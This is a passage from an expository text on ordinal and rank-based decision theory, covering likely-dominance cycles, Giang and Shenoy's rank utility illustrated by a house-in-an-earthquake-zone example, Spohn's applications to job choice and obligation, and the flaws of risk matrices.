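Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three candidates, and a voting method turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive collective ranking. The method also ranks one candidate above another whenever all the voters do, and it ranks any two candidates using only the voters' preferences between those two. Then one voter must be a dictator, meaning that this voter's strict preferences always become the collective ones.

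A single person ranks the consequences the same way in every state, but an act can assign any consequence to any state, so three acts can come out in any order in any state. All six possible orders occur in the example. Decisions can therefore be as hard as elections, where voters can disagree about what is good. Fargier and Perny find that the difficulties remain when the person's ranking of consequences also varies from state to state.

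### Ordinal invariance

To show that no other rule using the same two rankings avoids cycles, we need to define a purely ordinal rule. Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, use a condition called ordinal invariance, under which a preference between two acts depends only on which of them has the better consequence in each state. Fargier and Perny call essentially the same condition qualitative independence and describe it as the counterpart of Arrow's requirement about pairs of candidates.

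Ordinal invariance allows only one kind of rule. Let A be the event that f does better than g, and B the event that g does better than f. Take any two consequences, one better than the other, and two bets on them. The first bet yields the better consequence if A occurs and the worse one otherwise. The second is the same bet with B in place of A.

The bet on A does better in A, the bet on B does better in B, and they tie everywhere else, so the two bets compare in each state exactly as f and g do. By ordinal invariance, a person must prefer f to g exactly when they prefer the bet on A to the bet on B. Savage defines thinking A more likely than B as preferring to bet on A, so the person prefers f to g exactly when they think A, where f does better, is more likely than B, where g does better.

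The argument rests on few other assumptions. The person must be able to compare any two guaranteed consequences, and their preference between the two must be the same in every state that matters to them. They need not be able to compare every pair of acts.

Given this result, anyone who dislikes the rule would naturally object to ordinal invariance. Bouyssou and Pirlot observe that the condition is strong and applies only to rules of this type, so it does little to explain how these rules differ from more traditional theories. Anyone who thinks that a gain of 115 should count for more than a gain of 5 already rejects the condition. It appeals to people who can say which of two consequences they prefer but not by how much.

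### What transitivity requires of beliefs

The cycle came from combining the rule with probabilities. Dubois and colleagues therefore ask which beliefs the rule can work with if cycles are unacceptable. They keep most of Savage's framework and assume that:

- The person can compare any two acts, and strict preference is transitive. Indifference need not be.
- Preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle.
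- The person ranks consequences the same way in every state they do not rule out.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes.
- There are at least three consequences, each better than the next.
- The person compares acts by the likely-dominance rule.

It follows that if a person thinks A more likely than B and also more likely than C, and A excludes both, then they must think A more likely than "B or C". The proof needs only three acts. For simplicity, let B and C exclude each other as well:

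| | A | B | C | None of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | best | middle | middle | middle |
| g | middle | best | middle | middle |
| h | worst | best | best | middle |

1. f does better than g in A, and g does better in B. Since A is more likely than B, the person prefers f to g.
2. g does better than h in A, and h does better in C. Since A is more likely than C, the person prefers g to h.
3. By transitivity, the person prefers f to h.
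4. f does better than h in A, and h does better in both B and C. The person can prefer f to h only if A is more likely than "B or C".

This is negligibility, which also misled the owner of the machine with many parts. In that example it came from taking the minimum of ranks, or from requiring beliefs to be closed under conjunction, but here it follows from conditions on preference, without any assumption about how likelihoods combine.

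The earlier probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for A, B and C violate negligibility. With these probabilities, the person still prefers f to g and g to h, but prefers h to f because h does better than f with probability 0.6. If the best, middle and worst outcomes have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the expected utilities are 1.4 for f, 1.3 for g and 1.2 for h, so expected utility ranks f above h, as transitivity requires.

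The two approaches disagree only about f and h. In the first two comparisons, every difference between consequences is one step, so counting steps gives the same result as counting states. In the third, f beats h by two steps in A, while h beats f by one step in B and C. Expected utility favours f because 0.4 × 2 is greater than 0.6 × 1, but the likely-dominance rule compares only the probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, and so favours h.

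A rule that cannot count the second step can avoid the cycle only if the person's beliefs already make "B or C" less likely than A. In *Qualitative decision theory*, Dubois, Fargier, Prade and colleagues (2002) conclude that ordinal invariance presupposes comparative possibility, the ordering of events behind possibility grades. The philosopher David Lewis introduced this ordering in his work on counterfactuals.

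Together with a further principle about unanimity, the conditions listed above lead to a family of possibility orderings of the states rather than a single one. The person counts one of two mutually exclusive events as more likely only when all the orderings agree. Dubois, Fargier and Perny show in the 2003 paper that if preferences also satisfy postulates of unanimity and anonymity, the family reduces to a single ordering and the person's beliefs must take the form of a necessity measure. Anonymity comes from voting theory, where it means that exchanging two voters' ballots does not change the result. The preferences determine the order of the necessity grades, but the numbers attached to them are arbitrary.

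### States with a veto

Fargier and Perny describe the consequences for decisions. They assume ordinal invariance, transitive strict preference and at least three levels of consequence, and they allow some acts to be incomparable. They prove that there is always exactly one group of states with two powers:

- If f does better than g in every state in the group, the person prefers f, whatever happens in the other states.
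- Each state in the group has a veto. If f does better than g there, the person cannot strictly prefer g.

Voting theorists call such a group an oligarchy. When two acts are equally good in every state of the group, the comparison depends on a second group drawn from the remaining states, then on a third if the acts are equally good there too, and so on.

The rule is indecisive when the group is large. A completely ignorant person considers no state more likely than another, so the group contains every state, and the person prefers one act to another only when it is at least as good in every state. None of the three bets in the six-state example is at least as good as another in every state, so this person has no preference among them.

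The rule is reckless when the group is small, and probabilities always produce a small group. A state has a veto only if the other states together cannot outweigh it, so its probability must be at least one half. At most two states can meet this condition, and two can only if each has probability exactly one half and no other state is possible. In all other cases the group is a single state, and Fargier and Perny call the resulting rule "dictatorial".

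The same reasoning applies to the states that remain once we set the dictator aside. If strict preference is to be transitive over all acts, the probabilities must be big-stepped, except that the two least probable states may tie. Fargier and Perny illustrate this with three acts and three states, where x is better than y and y is better than z:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | x | y | z |
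| g | y | z | x |
| h | z | x | y |

If each state has probability 1/3, each act beats the next with probability 2/3 and the preferences form a cycle. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the person ranks the acts f, g, h, from best to worst, which is their order in s₁. In the six-state example, every ranking of the bets occurs in some state, so with big-stepped probabilities the person's ranking depends entirely on which state is most probable.

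Removing the cycle does not make the rule agree with expected utility. Suppose x, y and z have utilities 100, 1 and 0. With the big-stepped probabilities, the expected utilities of f, g and h are 60.3, 10.6 and 30.1. Both approaches put f first, but the likely-dominance rule prefers g to h because g is better by 1 in the most probable state. With the same probabilities, a person following the rule would accept a loss of 1,000 in each of s₂ and s₃ to gain 1 in s₁, which lowers expected utility by 399.4.

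If indifference must also be transitive, no two states that the person considers possible can be equally plausible. The person then compares acts by their outcomes in the most plausible state, and considers the next most plausible state only to break a tie. Such a person cannot be ignorant about anything, because one state must always be more plausible than the rest.

### The omelette without a shared scale

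The cook's decision shows the same recklessness. If the egg is fresh, the bowl is best, the cup is second and throwing the egg away is worst. If it is rotten, the order is reversed. The cook therefore ranks the acts by whichever state seems more likely, and ranks all three equally if he has no opinion about which that is.

Under the rule, the cup is never the only best choice, whatever the cook believes about the egg, because it comes second in both states. If the probability of a fresh egg is 0.51, even the cook with the hungry family should follow the rule and break it into the bowl, although maximizing expected utility would require a probability of about 0.96. Dubois and colleagues write that following the rule leads to "many starving days, and garbage cans with lots of spoiled fresh eggs". Although they found each of the rule's principles reasonable, they reject its advice and recommend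 using the cup in cases of serious doubt.

### Ways out

One response is to accept the cycles. Bouyssou and Pirlot cite the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who argued that models allowing intransitive preferences are worth studying. Fargier and Perny think the rule might explain cyclic choices that people make. That may be a good reason to use the rule in psychology, but it does not help someone who has to pick one of the three bets.

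The person could instead leave some acts unranked. Someone with several possibility orderings might prefer f to g only when the likely-dominance rule favours f under all of them. If a cook finds a fresh egg more plausible on one ordering and a rotten egg more plausible on another, no preference among the three acts follows. This reflects how little the cook knows, but the cook still has to choose an act. The theorem about oligarchies also covers incomplete preferences, so leaving acts unranked does not remove the vetoes.

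Allowing intransitive indifference is slightly less restrictive, because it lets a person find several states equally plausible, which a fully transitive ranking forbids. Suppose a cook with no opinion about the egg is offered a small coin for using the bowl. Using the bowl with the coin is better than using it without, whatever the state of the egg. Yet both tie with throwing the egg away, which is still better if the egg is rotten and worse if it is fresh. These ties would be inconsistent if a tie meant equal value, so it makes more sense to read a tie as meaning that the cook has no reason to favour either act.

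Fargier and Perny consider requiring only that strict preference has no cycles, since this guarantees that any finite menu contains an act to which the person prefers no other. They find that even this weaker requirement forces some state to have an absolute veto. They also consider applying transitivity only to acts that the person could perform. This does not help if the available acts include all 27 ways of assigning three consequences to three states. A smaller menu may be free of cycles, as the cook's is, but the three bets form a cycle by themselves.

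More promising is to relax ordinal invariance itself. Fargier and Perny suggest comparing acts through a target, such as the least payoff the person would find acceptable. One act is then at least as good as another if it is at least as likely to reach the target. This still needs only a ranking of consequences and a ranking of events, and it cannot produce cycles if the likelihood ranking is transitive. The six-state bets give:

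| Target | f reaches it | g reaches it | h reaches it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 9/9 | 8/9 | 6/9 | f |
| 0 | 6/9 | 6/9 | 6/9 | any |
| 10 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 | g or h |
| 20 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 | h |
| 100 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 | f or g |

The choice depends heavily on the target, and the rankings of consequences and events do not determine which target to use. No target in the table makes g, the bet with the highest expected utility, the only best choice. One can avoid choosing a target by preferring one act to another only if it is at least as likely to reach each possible target, which is an ordinal version of stochastic dominance. No bet here meets this condition against either of the others.

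Targets do let the cook be cautious. If the cook wants an outcome at least as good as a five-egg omelette with a cup to wash, which has grade 3, breaking the egg into the cup is certain to reach the target. Breaking it into the bowl reaches the target only if the egg is fresh, and throwing it away only if it is rotten. But the cook then prefers the cup even when a rotten egg is extremely unlikely, because a six-egg omelette without washing-up counts no more than an outcome that just meets the target.

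The remaining option is to put likelihood and value back on a shared scale. Dubois and colleagues consider the pessimistic criterion more satisfactory for the omelette because it recommends the cup under ignorance, though they acknowledge that supporters of a purely ordinal approach may question comparing likelihood with value. The criterion also brings back ties that the likely-dominance rule would break. Dubois and Fargier (2003), in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, find the same trade-off across ordinal rules. Some leave too many acts incomparable, some lead to overly risky choices because they focus on the most plausible states, and some use scales too coarse to separate acts that differ.

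## Building a house in an earthquake zone: expected utility computed with ranks

The ordinal rules so far only compare grades. Ranks can also be added, because the rank of "A and B" is the rank of A plus the rank of B given A. This allows a closer imitation of expected utility. *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (Giang and Shenoy, 2013) replaces the probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with ranks. Giang and Shenoy first presented the theory in 2000.

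### Lotteries with ranks

A lottery here is a list of prizes with a rank for each, at least one of which is 0. If "no damage" has rank 0 and "complete destruction" has rank 3, and nothing else can happen, the holder believes with firmness 3 that there will be no damage. A standard lottery is one that can yield only the best prize or the worst. The six axioms are:

1. The person can put the prizes in order, from best to worst.
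2. A lottery that has other lotteries as prizes is exactly as good as the one-stage lottery that the arithmetic of ranks produces from it.
3. Swapping a prize for an equally good lottery makes no difference.
4. Every prize is exactly as good as some standard lottery (quasi-continuity).
5. The person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive.
6. Of two standard lotteries, the person prefers the one that gives more reason to believe in the best prize, or less reason to believe in the worst.

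Applying the second axiom means adding the ranks along each path through the stages and taking the smallest total, as for the boat's survey.

In Dubois and Prade's possibilistic theory, two surprising steps in a row are only as surprising as the more surprising of them, because the theory does not add degrees of surprise along a path. Giang and Shenoy think addition is more realistic because it uses the independence of the stages. But when they later adapted their own theory to possibility grades, they adopted Dubois and Prade's cruder rule.

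Quasi-continuity is the hardest axiom for a person to satisfy. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a lottery can match a prize exactly, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Ranks are whole numbers, so the standard lotteries have gaps between them. Giang and Shenoy compare these lotteries to the knots of a fishing net, and a prize that falls between two knots has to count as equal to one of them. They defend this by treating every preference as approximate. They also concede that a homeowner may be unable to compare an earthquake of intensity 5 with a gamble between no earthquake and the most intense one, a comparison the axiom requires.

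### A utility in two parts

The axioms imply that every lottery is as good as one particular standard lottery. The original lottery's utility is the pair (x, y), where x is the rank of the best prize in that standard lottery and y is the rank of the worst. At least one of these ranks is always 0.

A utility of (0, 3) is good because the person would be equally happy with a gamble in which they firmly believe they will get the best prize. A utility of (3, 0) is bad because it is equivalent to a gamble in which they firmly believe they will get the worst prize, and (0, 0) is equivalent to one in which they have no view about which prize they will get. The difference y − x ranks all pairs (x, y), and a larger difference is better.

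The best prize has utility (0, ∞) and the worst has utility (∞, 0). Spohn finds these infinities embarrassing at first but harmless. They mean only that a standard lottery guarantees the best prize if and only if the worst prize has rank infinity.

Giang and Shenoy's theorem gives the utility of any lottery. If prize oᵢ has rank δᵢ, then

U(lottery) = min over all i of {δᵢ + U(oᵢ)}.

Adding a rank to a pair means adding it to both numbers, and taking the minimum of several pairs means taking it separately for each number. The formula is the one for expected utility, with probabilities translated into ranks in the usual way.

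The utilities are unique once the ranks are fixed. But the unit of rank is arbitrary, and Spohn points out that the utilities change with it, so doubling every rank means doubling every utility. The theory therefore puts likelihood and value on the same scale, by defining the value of a prize as the degree of belief that makes a gamble equally attractive.

### The homeowner's table

Giang and Shenoy consider a person who plans to build a house in an earthquake zone. They quote the United States Geological Survey as saying that scientists have never predicted a major earthquake and don't expect to, and they conclude that there is too little information for a probability distribution. That conclusion seems hasty, since one can know how often earthquakes happen without being able to predict the next one, though a homeowner may not know even that.

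Intensities run from 0, no earthquake, to 12, total damage. The homeowner has a utility and a rank for each:

| Intensity | Utility | Rank | Rank + utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, ∞) | 4 | (4, ∞) |
| 1 | (0, 7) | 3 | (3, 10) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | (2, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 1 | (4, 1) |
| 6 | (4, 0) | 2 | (6, 2) |
| 7 | (6, 0) | 2 | (8, 2) |
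| 8 | (9, 0) | 3 | (12, 3) |
| 9 | (11, 0) | 4 | (15, 4) |
| 10 | (14, 0) | 5 | (19, 5) |
| 11 | (18, 0) | 6 | (24, 6) |
| 12 | (21, 0) | 7 | (28, 7) |

Only intensity 4 has rank 0, so the homeowner believes with firmness 1 that an earthquake of intensity 4 will occur. In the last column, the smallest first number is 1, from intensity 3, and the smallest second number is 0, from intensity 4. The utility of the whole situation is therefore (1, 0), which falls between the utilities of intensity 3, (0, 0), and intensity 4, (2, 0). Strictly, the axioms require (∞, 0) for intensity 12, but that would not change the result.

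Giang and Shenoy describe the situation as slightly unacceptable and advise building a house that can survive intensity 4. This advice does not follow directly from the theorem, because (1, 0) is the value of facing these earthquakes, not of owning any particular house.

To compare houses, we assume that a house built for a given intensity suffers no damage up to that intensity and the damage in the table beyond it. A house built for intensity 3 is still worth only (1, 0). One built for intensity 4 is worth (0, 1), one built for 5 or 6 is worth (0, 2), and one built for 7 is worth (0, 3). Intensity 4 is the lowest standard that makes the situation acceptable, which supports the advice. But stronger houses are better still, and because the table leaves out building costs, it can't be used to decide how strong the house should be.

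### Expected utility by orders of magnitude

The formula has a second justification, which does not depend on the axioms. Give the best prize utility 1 and the worst utility 0, and write u₁, u₂ and so on for the utilities of the prizes. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected utility is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Suppose we know each probability pᵢ and utility uᵢ only to within an order of magnitude, so that pᵢ is roughly b to the power δᵢ and uᵢ is roughly b to the power xᵢ, for some small base b. As with probabilities alone, exponents add when we multiply, and the term with the smallest exponent dominates a sum. The order of magnitude of the expected utility is therefore the minimum of δᵢ + xᵢ.

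Giang and Shenoy give this derivation for a single number, which is the first number in the pair. The second follows by the same argument if we replace each utility uᵢ by the shortfall 1 − uᵢ, the amount by which a prize falls short of the best one. A pair therefore records two orders of magnitude, one for the expected utility and one for the expected shortfall. With base one tenth, the pairs near the middle of the scale correspond to these utilities:

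| Pair | Utility between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| (0, 2) | above 0.99, up to 0.999 |
| (0, 1) | above 0.9, up to 0.99 |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| (1, 0) | 0.01 up to 0.1 |
| (2, 0) | 0.001 up to 0.01 |

The scale is very fine at both ends and very coarse in between, where four fifths of the range share one pair.

This reading also shows that the homeowner's assessments are odd. Giang and Shenoy explain that earthquakes of intensity up to 5 rattle doors, break dishes and crack weak plaster. Yet intensity 4 has utility (2, 0), which is less than a hundredth of the way from complete destruction to no damage.

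### Making the strongest earthquake plausible

Suppose the homeowner reads a worrying report and lowers the rank of intensity 12 from 7 to 0, so that total destruction would no longer be a surprise. The last row of the table changes from (28, 7) to (21, 0). The smallest numbers in the column are still 1 and 0, so the utility is still (1, 0). It would be (1, 0) even if every intensity above 4 had rank 0.

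The minimum rule partly explains this. Lowering the rank of one outcome can only lower the numbers in that outcome's row. A lower first number raises the utility, and the second number cannot fall below 0. So once the second number is 0, no outcome, however bad, can reduce the utility by becoming more plausible while the other ranks stay the same. Probabilities behave differently because they must add up to 1, so if destruction becomes more probable, something else must become less probable.

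The assessments are the other part. If the homeowner already expects something almost as bad as destruction, destruction itself makes little difference, and expected utility should hardly move either. To separate the two effects, we can give the homeowner probabilities that match the ranks: 0.05 for each outcome with rank 1, 0.005 for rank 2 and so on, with the remaining 0.88 for intensity 4. Utilities can come from the corresponding bands in the same way. The worrying report then raises the probability of intensity 12 to one half and halves all the others, which leaves their ranks unchanged. The results for three sets of assessments are:

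| How bad is intensity 4? | Rank-based utility, before and after | Expected utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Almost as bad as destruction (original table) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.035 and 0.017 |
| About halfway | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0.49 and 0.25 |
| Almost harmless | (0, 4) and (0, 0) | 0.9999 and 0.50 |

With the original assessments, expected utility falls by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank-based result does not change, but there was little change to detect, mainly because of those assessments.

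In the second row, intensity 4 has utility (0, 0), intensity 3 has (0, 1) and the rest are as before. Expected utility drops by a quarter of the scale. The rank-based utility still does not change, this time because of the minimum rule and the width of the middle band.

The third homeowner cares little about broken dishes. Intensities 1 to 9 have utilities from (0, 8) down to (0, 0), and the last three have utilities (1, 0), (3, 0) and (∞, 0). This time the report does change the theory's result. The homeowner regards the situation as equal to an earthquake of intensity 5 before the report and to one of intensity 9 after it.

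However, the utility stays at (0, 4) as the rank of intensity 12 drops from 7 to 4, because intensities 7, 8 and 9 each already contribute a second number of 4. Each further one-step drop in rank lowers the second number by one until the utility reaches (0, 0), where it stops changing. As long as intensity 4 remains unsurprising, a homeowner who puts the probability of destruction at 0.15 assigns the same utility as one who puts it at 0.85.

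Giang and Shenoy prefer their theory to Wald's rule, under which everyone in the region would build for intensity 12 however surprising it was. Avoiding this is a real advantage when destruction has rank 7, but less of one when destruction has rank 0, because under the original table the homeowner then has no more reason to worry than before.

### Agreement, ties and reversals

If the base is infinitely small, the formula is exact, and any difference between two rank-based utilities reflects a difference in expected utility. With a base of one tenth, rounding makes the formula approximate. Each product of a probability and a utility can be up to a hundred times smaller than the value computed from its ranks, and adding up to ten such products can make the total almost ten times larger. With no more than ten prizes, a gap of three between the first numbers of two lotteries therefore guarantees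 that the lottery with the smaller first number has the higher expected utility. The same gap between the second numbers guarantees a difference in expected shortfall.

When the gap between rank-based utilities is smaller, they can favour the option with the lower expected utility. Suppose one lottery gives a 0.2 chance of a prize with utility 0.2, and another gives a 0.09 chance of the best prize. Both yield the worst prize otherwise. The first lottery has a rank-based utility of (0, 0) and the second has (1, 0), so the ranks favour the first, even though its expected utility is 0.04 and the second's is 0.09.

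The theory cannot distinguish two lotteries that have the same pair. A 0.2 chance and a 0.8 chance of the best prize, with the worst prize as the alternative, both have utility (0, 0). Giang and Shenoy acknowledge that such ties also occur higher up the scale, where the theory makes finer distinctions. In the homeowner's table, a guaranteed earthquake of intensity 1 has utility (0, 7). If intensity 2 is also possible, with rank 5, the second number is min{7, 5 + 2} = 7, so the added risk does not change the utility. This violates strict dominance, and Giang and Shenoy criticize the pessimistic criterion for the same violation.

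### A job offer

Spohn applies the theory to a choice between careers. An academic with tenure in a moderately satisfying job is offered an exciting research position without tenure. After five years, the new employer will either grant tenure or let the academic go. The best outcome is tenure in the new job, the second best is keeping the present job, and the worst is having to look for another job.

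Suppose the present job has utility (0, 0). The academic should accept the offer if they believe they will get tenure and decline it if they believe they will not. If they have no view, they may do either.

Expected utility never contradicts this advice, but it is often more definite. It recommends the new job when the probability of tenure exceeds the utility of the present job. On the order-of-magnitude reading, that utility lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and believing in tenure means giving it a probability above 0.9. If the present job has utility 0.3 and tenure has probability 0.6, expected utility clearly recommends accepting the new job, but the ranks do not settle the choice.

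Spohn then adds a counter-offer from the present employer, a promotion programme that leads either to a promotion with utility (0, x), where x is above 0, or back to the present job. The academic should now accept the new job if their confidence in tenure exceeds the smaller of x and their confidence in the promotion.

For example, let x be 2. If the academic believes in the promotion with firmness 3, staying is worth (0, 2), and leaving is justified only if they believe in tenure with firmness 3 or more. If they believe in the promotion with firmness 1, staying is worth (0, 1), and a belief in tenure with firmness 2 is enough. In the second case, staying would still be worth (0, 1) if the value of the promotion rose from 2 to 20.

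The rule can give the wrong answer when the academic disbelieves in the promotion, because disbelief counts as negative confidence. Suppose the academic disbelieves in the promotion with firmness 2 and in tenure with firmness 1. Under the rule they should leave, since −1 is greater than −2. But by the theorem, staying is worth (0, 0), because they will probably just keep their present job, and leaving is worth (1, 0), so they should stay. The rule is correct if confidence in the promotion counts as 0 whenever the academic disbelieves in it.

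The probabilistic rule has a similar shape. Let p be the probability of tenure and q the probability of promotion, with utility v for the promotion and u for the present job. Expected utility favours leaving when

1 − p < q(1 − v) + (1 − q)(1 − u).

The left side is the expected shortfall from leaving, and the right side is the expected shortfall from staying. The shortfall from staying has two parts, because the promotion is not quite as good as tenure in the new job and may not come at all. Ranks keep only the larger part, which is why Spohn's rule uses the smaller of two ranks.

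With u = 0.5, v = 0.995 and q = 0.95, the two parts are about 0.005 and 0.025, so the academic should leave if the probability of tenure is above 0.970. The ranks give a tie for every probability above 0.9 and up to 0.99.

Unlike in the simpler choice, ranks and expected utility can lead to opposite decisions here. Let u = 0.85, v = 0.9995 and q = 0.98, and let tenure have probability 0.995. The academic believes in tenure with firmness 2 and in the promotion with firmness 1, while x is 3, so leaving is better by the ranks. But staying has an expected utility of about 0.9965, slightly more than the 0.995 from leaving. The chance of missing the promotion is 0.02 and the loss would be 0.15, so the expected loss is 0.003. Adding the ranks overstates this expected loss by an order of magnitude.

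Spohn finds the advice plausible in this case but grants that it may look quite implausible in others. He adds that it may then be hard to tell whether the theory is wrong or standard decision theory has shaped our intuitions. In an example like the last one, the advice seems clearly mistaken for someone with reliable probabilities, but less clearly so for someone whose ranks never came from probabilities, which is how Spohn thinks of ranks.

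### Missing applications

Spohn's larger worry is that nobody knows what such theories amount to in practice. Standard decision theory has grown into statistics, planning and game theory, while the alternatives mostly have only axioms. Spohn notes that the 2001 paper on possibility theory by Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin contains no examples, and that Giang and Shenoy's paper contains one small one. He suggests trying to translate an advanced textbook on statistical decisions or planning into the terms of an alternative theory.

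Game theory looks especially hard to handle with ranks. Spohn asks what could correspond to a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players choose at random and none can gain by changing their own odds. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show heads with probability exactly one half. A player who shows heads 80% of the time will usually lose to an opponent who notices.

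Heads and tails both rank as unsurprising whether the player shows heads 50% or 80% of the time. Either reply is worth (0, 0) to the opponent, so the opponent has no reason to exploit a bias toward heads. An equilibrium defined directly by these ranks would therefore permit strategies that lose money steadily.

Spohn understands why the field does not attract economists but does not think they should dismiss it. He argues that ranks have proved successful as an account of belief, so if they fit badly into a theory of action, the attempts to build such a theory may be at fault.

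### From utility to obligation

Some of the most developed uses of rank-based values concern obligation. In 1993, the computer scientist Judea Pearl combined a ranking of beliefs with a ranking of utilities in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013). On his account, "you ought to do A if C" means that, given C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it, so a small advantage creates no obligation. Pearl suggests a risk-averse treatment of ambiguous situations, which ranks them very low, but he allows other attitudes. Giang and Shenoy credit Pearl's group with several decision rules of this kind and see their own contribution as supplying the axioms.

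In *Defeasible Normative Reasoning* (2020), Spohn distinguishes purely normative obligations from fact-regarding ones, which also depend on what a person believes. One ranking function represents how strictly the norms forbid each state, and another represents how firmly the person disbelieves it. Spohn proposes that the sum of the two functions represents the fact-regarding obligations.

For example, suppose the only norm is that houses should not collapse, and a collapse violates it to degree 2. The homeowner believes that a reinforced house will stand and that an unreinforced one will not:

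| | House stands | House collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Not reinforced | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

In each cell, the first number comes from the norm and the second from belief. The norm alone does not forbid leaving a house unreinforced, because an unreinforced house that stands does not violate it. When the two numbers are added, "not reinforced" has rank min{1, 2} = 1, so the homeowner ought to reinforce the house. If the homeowner comes to think that an unreinforced house might well stand, this rank falls to 0 and the obligation disappears.

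The calculation takes the minimum of rank plus disutility, which is also the form of the first number in Giang and Shenoy's pair. The philosopher Franz Huber suggested essentially the same formula to Spohn and called the result "anticipated regret" because it counts only negative utilities.

Spohn's *Räsonieren mit bedingten Normen* uses fact-regarding norms to resolve Chisholm's paradox, a standard test for logics of obligation. In the paradox, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Simple logics of obligation cannot represent these four statements as both consistent and independent of one another, although they seem to be both.

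Spohn (2025), in *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic*, combines this work with utility theory. He now holds that any formal account of belief should be extendable to a decision theory, because beliefs ultimately show themselves in rational action. He considers Giang and Shenoy's theory the only such extension of ranking theory so far, and he modifies it to connect it with conditional deontic logic, the logic of statements such as "if C, then A ought to be done". He argues that this connection advances conditional deontic logic and can inform legal theory, which he takes as evidence that the modified decision theory is worth developing further.

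## Risk matrices: ordinal scores in everyday use

Theories of rank-based utility have few applications, but many organizations routinely grade likelihood and value separately and then combine the grades. They usually do this with a risk matrix, a table with grades of likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. They place each hazard in a cell, and the cell's label or colour gives the hazard's priority. As Pickering explains in *Risk matrices*, organizations use the results to rank hazards, justify proposals and show that a safety measure has reduced a risk.

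This matrix comes from MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard:

| | Improbable | Remote | Occasional | Probable | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | medium | high | high | high | high |
| Critical | low | medium | high | high | high |
| Marginal | low | low | medium | medium | high |
| Negligible | low | low | low | low | medium |

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies a risk matrix to two fuel leaks, an example taken from *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, the top frequency grade. An ounce of fuel is negligible, so the first leak has medium priority. Ten pounds is at least marginal, so the second has high priority. But the first leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as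 much as the second. The matrix gives the second leak a higher severity grade because its spills are 160 times larger, but it gives both leaks the same frequency grade even though the first spills 840 times as often.

### When adding scores makes sense

Many organizations number the grades and then add or multiply them. Krisper objects that numbers on an ordinal scale only indicate order, so their sums and products are meaningless. This is right for arbitrary scores. But some scores are logarithms, and adding them is a valid way to multiply the quantities they represent.

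The International Maritime Organization (IMO) uses scores of this kind to assess new shipping rules, in a procedure that IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* traces partly to the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988. The guidelines contain example tables for a frequency index (FI) and a severity index (SI). Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), a joint proposal with the association of ship classification societies, would add explicit formulas:

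- FI = 6 + log F, where F is how often the accident happens per ship per year.
- SI = 3 + log S, where S is the number of deaths, with injuries converted into equivalent deaths.

With logarithms to base ten, FI + SI = 9 + log(F × S). Since F × S is the expected number of deaths per ship per year, each extra point means ten times the expected loss. The homeowner in the earthquake zone added ranks for the same reason. Multiplying the indices has no such justification:

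| Accident | F | S | Expected deaths | FI + SI | FI × SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury, ten times a year | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 |
| Ten deaths, once in 100 ship-years | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 16 |
| Ten deaths, once in 1,000 ship-years | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 12 |

Adding the scores puts the three accidents in the right order, but multiplying them ranks the third accident above the first, even though the third has only a tenth of the expected loss.

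Rounding the indices to whole numbers causes the same kind of error as rounding probabilities to ranks. If each grade spans a factor of ten, two accidents with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. The formulas avoid this by allowing fractional indices. For example, an accident that kills thirty people once in 300 ship-years has a total of 4.48 + 3.52 = 8, which is correct for an expected loss of 0.1 deaths per ship-year.

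Addition also requires the steps on both scales to represent the same ratio. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The size grades are 1 for up to 0.1 litres, 2 for up to 1, 3 for up to 10 and 4 for anything more. The frequency grades are 1 for yearly, 2 for monthly, 3 for weekly and 4 for daily. If twice a year counts as yearly, the car scores 2 for size and 3 for frequency, and the plane scores 4 and 1. Adding the scores gives a tie at 5, and multiplying them ranks the car's leak as worse, by 6 to 4, although the car loses 26 litres a year and the plane loses 200.

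Some likelihood grades cannot be turned into logarithms. VMIA, a public insurer in the Australian state of Victoria, gives an example in which a risk is "rare" if all its controls are strong and have no known gaps. A manager may find controls easier to judge than frequency, but two risks with equally strong controls can have very different probabilities.

### Cox's conditions

Cox judges a matrix by whether its priorities agree with expected loss, defined as probability times severity. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out his argument for a matrix in which both scales run from 0 to 1, green is the lowest priority and red the highest. Cox proposes three conditions:

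- **Weak consistency:** Every hazard in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every hazard in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** A hazard whose probability and severity both rise gradually cannot go from green to red without passing through another colour.
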